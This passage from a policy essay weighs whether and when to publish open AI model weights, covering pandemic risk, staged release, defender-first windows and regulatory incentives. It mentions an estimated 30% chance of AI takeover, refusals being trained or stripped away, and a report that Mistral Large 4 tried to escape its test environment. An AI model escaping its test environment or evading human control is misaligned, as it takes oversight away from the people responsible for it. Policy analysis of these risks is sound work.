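The case that open weights help defenders is strongest in software, where a fix can sometimes reach users within days. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei gives biology as a counterexample. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

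That example supports him on manufacturing and delivery more than on invention. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Two years later, most people in the poorest countries still hadn't had a dose. A better AI model might speed up vaccine development, but it would help much less with building factories or giving injections.

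Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and the defence takes three years. If both sides get the same model on the same day, people are exposed for two and a half years. Delaying publication closes that gap only if somebody uses the time to build defences. But the delay does little to hinder vaccine makers and public health agencies, because they are few and easy to identify, and a developer can give them hosted access. That is harder to do for the people who maintain the world's software, because they are far more numerous and many are volunteers.

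Amodei wants to settle the question with tests. A test could show whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but part of his case depends on how long a vaccination campaign would take, which has to be estimated from public health evidence rather than model evaluations.

### Brooks's case against precaution

Ben Brooks argues in his 2025 AI Frontiers commentary that uncertain dangers already have too much influence. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta, once a champion of open frontier models, had begun to cite new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its best models. Brooks concludes that companies are coming to openly release only models that are behind the frontier. He adds that precautionary laws would reinforce this pattern, because a company that keeps control of its model can comply more easily with rules on licensing, exports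 and liability for misuse.

He then argues that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify this. Developers aren't the only people who can prevent harm, since banks can block payments and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control dangerous materials. If governments restrict open models anyway, and frontier AI becomes essential, he expects everyone to depend on a few companies for it, which he calls "digital feudalism". Users would be less able to check a model for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs or keep their data from its developer.

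Precaution burdens some developers more than others. Liability for every later use of a model would raise costs for a developer that hosts the model, but it might make publishing the weights impossible.

Brooks's treatment of uncertainty is less convincing. He says that risk depends on how confident we are in an estimate as well as on probability and consequences, and he wants restrictions to meet a minimum level of confidence. But an uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high. If a release is equally likely to cause a harm of 0 or 600, the expected harm is 300, the same as if the harm were certain to be 300. Reducing that figure because of the uncertainty would count the same doubt twice. Digital feudalism is also an uncertain forecast, but he doesn't hold it to the same standard.

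Some of his evidence is also outdated. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is hard to defend for hacking now that GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes into working attacks.

Brooks's evidence of benefits comes largely from models behind the frontier. He reports that developers had shared 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, which shows that people want to adapt open models, but not that they need to adapt the most capable model as soon as it exists. He makes his case conditional on frontier models being necessary for useful applications, but gives little evidence that they are.

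### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts a much higher estimate of the danger but still thinks openness might do more good than harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing them would cause, on average, about 100,000 more deaths a year than if only closed models had this ability and good safeguards limited its use. In most years nothing would happen, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

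He starts from about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and says that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. These figures don't quite produce 100,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000, and reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.33%. The possibility of worse pandemics might explain the difference, as might his suggestion that a widely reported attack could inspire others. But if the extra chance is only 0.1%, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

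He doesn't derive the 0.1% either. He says it depends heavily on how many terrorists are competent enough to try, which is very uncertain.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large, and Nagle and Yue's figures support him. Even at 30,000 deaths a year and $1 million per life, the cost is $30 billion a year. Losing every open model would have cost their users at most $1.23 billion in 2025, or about $12 billion if the market were ten times larger. Lower prices for closed models would add to the benefits of openness, but they would have to add a lot to make up the difference.

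He thinks release could still be justified by its effect on a larger danger. He sees roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over. Counting other causes too, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Published weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model however they like, study it without its safety training and examine its internal workings. He also expects open models to make people more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce the risk of takeover and of coups.

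A very small effect would be enough to change the result. With about eight billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Each year of public access to the models would need to reduce that total by only about one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. Nobody can measure such a small effect, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt grants that open models could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that outweighed the help to safety research, open models would make both dangers worse. His conclusion therefore depends on judging which of these two unmeasured effects is larger.

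The research benefit may also be smaller than he assumes. A commenter on the post objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which will take longer to become dangerous. Someone replied that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and will probably move to somewhat larger ones.

Greenblatt doesn't advocate releasing such models, because he says doing so would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he thinks people who are mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against their release. He would probably consider release harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, spread and sustain themselves without help, or help develop new biological weapons. He also says open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

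He also proposes ways to reduce the deaths. Removing virology data from a model's training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, although a terrorist could add that data back with further training. Much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability. If a government could introduce such screening within a year, waiting for it would avoid the most dangerous year of publication but lose a year of outside research. The research he values has a deadline, so that year might matter, but it is hard to believe that a year of research would usually be worth 100,000 lives.

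### What needs the newest weights

Older open models already provide many of the benefits that deferring release seems to take away, including privacy and independence from a host. Researchers can study their internals, and much safety research doesn't need the most capable model. Older models are also good enough for much ordinary work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks and may cost up to 50 times less. The savings that Nagle and Yue simulated didn't require any new release.

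The newest weights matter most to people who have to keep up with an opponent or study something new. A security team facing attackers with this month's best model may need an equally capable one, without a host's safeguards blocking its work. Researchers studying how the most capable systems mislead their testers can't learn this from a model that is too weak to do it. Open models also need to be recent to put competitive pressure on the leading developers.

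Defenders against a pandemic have much less use for new weights, because hosted access would serve most of their research and because manufacturing and delivery limit them more.

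## Releasing in stages

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, by publishing the weights late, sharing them with selected recipients first, or both. This lets a developer deliver some of the model's benefits early and still stop if something goes wrong. For example, a hosted model can reduce a clinic's paperwork or help a security team find flaws, and the developer can switch it off if it proves dangerous. But publishing the weights is irreversible whenever it happens. Keeping the option to withhold them is useful only if the earlier steps could produce evidence that changes the decision about whether to publish.

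### Forms of staged release

The most common form of staged release is to offer hosted access before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines, an American startup led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, describes a long version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would first offer hosted access to a limited group, then to the public under monitoring, and would publish the weights only if the evidence supported doing so.

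A staged release would add hosted fine-tuning between hosted access and publication. Customers would train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness. It is riskier than ordinary hosted access because customers might train the refusals away, but the provider can watch for this and cut them off. It also gives the developer some evidence of what people do once they can modify a model. But it doesn't give users independence. A hospital would still have to send its records to someone else's computers, and the Hugging Face team would still have needed a host's permission to analyse attack commands.

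In a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders access to the model before it publishes the weights. The defenders can use hosted access, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, or receive the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users, for approved purposes. As the LLaMA leak showed, a developer that hands out copies loses much of its ability to stop the release, so hosted access is the better choice whenever it meets the defenders' needs.

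A developer can also publish its older models on a schedule, once newer ones have replaced them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year. By the time an old model comes out, defenders may have had a year with a stronger one. That is reassuring about hacking but much less so about pathogens, because the danger from them doesn't fade in the same way.

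### What developers learned while they waited

The table compares four staged or delayed releases. The GPT-2 and Kimi K3 intervals are Commey's.

| Model | Interval before the weights | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days from announcement to the largest version | Anyone could download smaller versions |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 25 days from the announcement of a delay | No public access |
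| Kimi K3 (2026) | 11 days from announcement | Anyone could use it on Moonshot's servers |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 23 days from preview | Anyone could use a preview on Mistral's servers |

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. In February 2019 it published only a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size, and it released two larger versions before the full model in November. Because people had their own copies, OpenAI could look for misuse that hosted access would not have revealed, and it reported no strong evidence of any. Its partners found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

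Two recent graduates had already published their own full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, after spending about $50,000 on computing, so OpenAI's last few months of waiting kept very little out of circulation. The absence of misuse of the smaller versions was also only modest evidence about the full model, since a larger model may be able to do things a smaller one can't.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for a narrower purpose. In July 2025, about a week before the planned release, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, together with its study of worst-case risks.

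For that study, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They gave one version a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained another to solve hacking challenges. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The biological version was perhaps slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

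This is a much better test for an open release than counting how often a model refuses, because it measures what is left after someone removes the safeguards. But it measures only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models in 2026. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found them no more useful for weapons or hacking than open models people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company previewed the smaller model, Inkling-Small, in July and promised to release its weights after testing. It later released them.

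The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out were probably too few to learn much. A developer can find surprising behaviour in that time, but it can hardly investigate the behaviour, fix it and test the fix. Moonshot had also said roughly when it would publish the weights, and a company that has announced a date has a reason not to look very hard for problems.

Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them 23 days later, on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* says that Mistral planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the release. Mistral also told reporters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment. The company said it had expected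 this and been able to prevent it.

Mistral kept training Large 4 during the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Tests of the preview may therefore have understated what the downloadable version could do. A model that gets better at finding flaws for defenders may also get better at finding them for attackers, and News.at reports that Mistral concedes the model could make real attacks easier. Mistral responds partly by saying that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but this is the company's own figure, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

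### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window has to give defenders time to protect something, and Commey calculates how likely it is to do so. Suppose the window lasts τ years. Defenders put their protection in place at a random time, at a constant rate of μ per year, while sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at the rate λ_S used earlier. The window works if defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

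The chance that the defenders finish within a very short time dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λ_S t). If the two are independent, the probability of success comes from multiplying them and adding up the results over the whole window:

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λ_S t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

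In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries find a substitute in three months (λ_S = 4). A one-year window succeeds with probability (0.5/4.5) × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11%. Extending the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. If defenders worked twice as fast, a one-year window would succeed about 20% of the time, so the developer in this case should spend its effort on helping people install fixes.

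In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year. A window as long as the GPT-2 interval would then succeed about 66% of the time, a 23-day window about 14%, and an 11-day window about 7%. The baseline rates are illustrative assumptions, but a few weeks is short for a defence that usually takes months.

The formula also helps explain why staging is least reliable against pandemics. If a defence takes an average of three years to build and an adequate substitute arrives after an average of four months, staging succeeds only 10% of the time, even with an unlimited window. A developer would have to start building the defence long before it had a dangerous model.

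Even a success in this sense may protect few people. The formula models one representative deployment, and Commey notes that it leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected recipients. A cloud company might patch all its servers within a month while thousands of small hospitals patch nothing. He recommends ending the window when defenders reach particular milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software. He also recommends supporting organisations that could not install fixes alone.

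The vulnerabilities that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview don't by themselves show that the defenders' window worked, because the formula counts only installed protection. Anthropic also didn't choose when the defenders' lead would shrink, which depended on when Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

### Four release policies compared

Commey uses a fuller model to compare four policies. Under controlled access, the developer never publishes the weights. Under the defender-first policy, it gives selected defenders access to the AI model for up to two years, then publishes the weights with safeguards. Under the other two policies, it publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey's model combines the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and any lasting losses into a score for each policy. The score has no natural unit, and higher is better.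 Commey then varies thirteen assumptions together to produce 2,048 cases and records which policy scores highest in each.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of cases where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

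The baseline favours a window of 1.72 years. Commey doesn't recommend that length, because it is close to the longest window the model allows.

The baseline also assumes that published weights cause a lasting loss and that controlled access causes none, which is close to assuming premise 3. Commey tests this by letting controlled access cause lasting harm too, through a break-in at the host, political capture or many services failing at once. Permanent control is the best option in 25.8% of cases when that harm is in the lowest quarter of the range he tries, and in 12.7%, about half the share, when it is in the highest quarter.

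The level of opportunistic misuse matters even more. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when that level is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. This fits the earlier finding that withholding a model works best against people who can't steal or distil it.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When only the ranges change, the share of cases in which controlled access is best rises from 7.7% with narrower ranges to 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded weights are best in 33.4%. Many of the wins are also close, and 118 of the defender-first policy's 642 are by a negligible margin.

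Safeguarded weights do well partly because Commey's baseline assumes that the safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, since casual users won't bother to remove them. This seems optimistic, because a casual user can download a copy that someone else has already altered, and Hugging Face lists thousands. If safeguards deterred hardly anyone, their main effect would be to inconvenience legitimate users.

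### Speed limits

A government might want to control how quickly a company widens access without deciding every step itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo study this problem in a model where a company can scale up a technology but can't scale it back. People learn about the technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, but it's too eager to scale up, because it gains more than the public does from success or suffers less from failure.

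They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, revised as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge. The company may go slower than that, but not faster. For example, the cap on a hosted model might be 10,000 users in January and 100,000 in April, with a freeze if testers found a serious flaw.

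Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the public the best possible guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how eager it is. In the worst case, the company knows nothing extra, and the public does as well as it would if the regulator were in charge. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the cap allows. Because the company is more eager than the public, anything worrying enough to slow it down also gives the public good reason to want caution.

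When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule with that guarantee which the regulator would never later want to replace. The regulator therefore doesn't have to commit to it in advance.

A speed limit suits the hosted stages of a release much better than the publication of weights. A host can expand access from 10,000 users to 100,000, but publishing the weights takes a model from a controlled number of users to everyone in one jump. After that, the company no longer controls how widely the model is used, so the regulator can't hold the company to a cap. Although the mathematics allows for large jumps, if the only choices are to publish or not, the speed limit amounts to a ban until the regulator is satisfied, and nobody can learn from the steps in between. OpenAI came closest to a gradual release of weights when it published GPT-2 in increasing sizes.

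A cap also can't make a company release anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company moving more slowly than the cap allows is being cautious. But a company that sells hosted access may be moving slowly because it profits from having the only copy, and the public may gain nothing from that delay.

### Whether the weights ever follow

Commey's comparison assumes that a developer will publish when it said it would. Suppose a company earns $30 million a month more by keeping a model to itself than it would after publishing the weights. If it planned to publish today, it can make another $30 million by waiting a month, and it will face the same choice next month. A fine of $10 million for each month of delay wouldn't stop it from waiting, but a fine of $40 million would. Without a fine, a company that cares only about profit will wait until the model is so old that exclusive access is worth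 almost nothing. By the time the public got the weights, they would do little for competition.

The recent record looks better, since Moonshot, Mistral and Thinking Machines all published the weights they had promised, but they had good commercial reasons to do so. Few customers have the hardware to run Kimi K3 themselves, so many will presumably keep paying someone to host it. According to News.at, anyone offering Mistral Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Commey points out that companies may even publish too readily when other people suffer the misuse, for example to make a competitor's product less valuable. These kept promises are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if publishing threatened its main source of income.

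It can be hard to tell caution from self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Their safety concerns may be sincere, but a company that decides for itself when its model is safe to publish also decides when to face more competition. Thinking Machines has the opposite interest because its business is helping people customise models. It says its stages need not end in publication, and that it has not yet set out what evidence would move a model to the next stage or stop it from advancing.

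A binding promise to publish on a particular date would keep a developer from delaying release for profit, but it would also remove the developer's power to stop, which is the main reason for releasing in stages. The developer could instead promise to publish if the model passes named tests, and let someone independent judge the results. That could make a safe model more likely to be published without forcing the developer to publish one that failed.

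A law could also require releases. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments make leading laboratories publish small "analog" versions of their best models after a set delay. Governments would enforce this through existing rules, such as American export control law, and cap each analog at a small fraction of the full model's size. *Position* argues that findings about small models often carry over to large ones, so outside researchers could study safety without getting the most dangerous weights. This seems useful for research into how models work, but less so for research into behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Models this small would also put little pressure on the leading companies.

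### An antitrust safe harbour in return for weights

The laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, suggests using this protection as an incentive. Only laboratories that committed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations, would receive it.

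The laboratories seem to value this protection. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies directly about security because the law is too unclear. Lawfare describes a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already public, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. A safe harbour could therefore make the public safer even without any new open models.

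The proposal deals with the commitment problem better than a voluntary promise does, because a government could withdraw the protection from a laboratory that missed its dates. Releases could still be stopped, since a model that failed its evaluation would stay private. The proposal would also let startups plan around American releases, which the Manhattan Institute says are currently one-off events.

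But the safe harbour may not be valuable enough to secure laboratories' cooperation. A laboratory that earns billions from exclusive access could decline the deal and cooperate no more than it does now. One that joined reluctantly could submit a model that was likely to fail, or let the evaluation drag on. The deal would work better if a laboratory lost its protection whenever it went too long without publishing a capable model that had passed the evaluation.

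The cooperation could also reduce competition. Open developers keep up with closed ones partly through distillation, so if laboratories jointly stopped it, open-weight models might fall further behind. The public would gain American models released on a schedule, but models from everyone else might be weaker. A safe harbour would also limit antitrust law, which people who accept premise 3 usually expect to use against a monopoly later. Congress should at least confine the protection to specific security work and exclude agreements on prices, customers and release dates.

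The Manhattan Institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. Eventually there could be none, because as open models become more capable, a model good enough to compete with them is more likely to be dangerous. An evaluator might then approve a model only because equally dangerous ones were already public.

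### Monitoring first

The US government once considered a different kind of staging, in which each published model serves as a test for the next. In response to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an advocacy group, was among those that replied. In July 2024, NTIA advised monitoring open models first and restricting later ones only if the evidence justified it.

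This was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, and it let the public use them in the meantime. It works well if danger rises gradually, so that a slightly harmful model gives warning of a very harmful one. But if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, developers can withhold only future models. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, for example, could inform a decision about that model's successor, but anyone could already download GLM-5.3 itself.

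Monitoring also preserves the option to restrict future models only if someone is still able and willing to restrict them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI still does much of the testing that NTIA wanted, but the most capable open models now come mainly from Chinese companies. An American agency can't stop those companies from publishing their next model.
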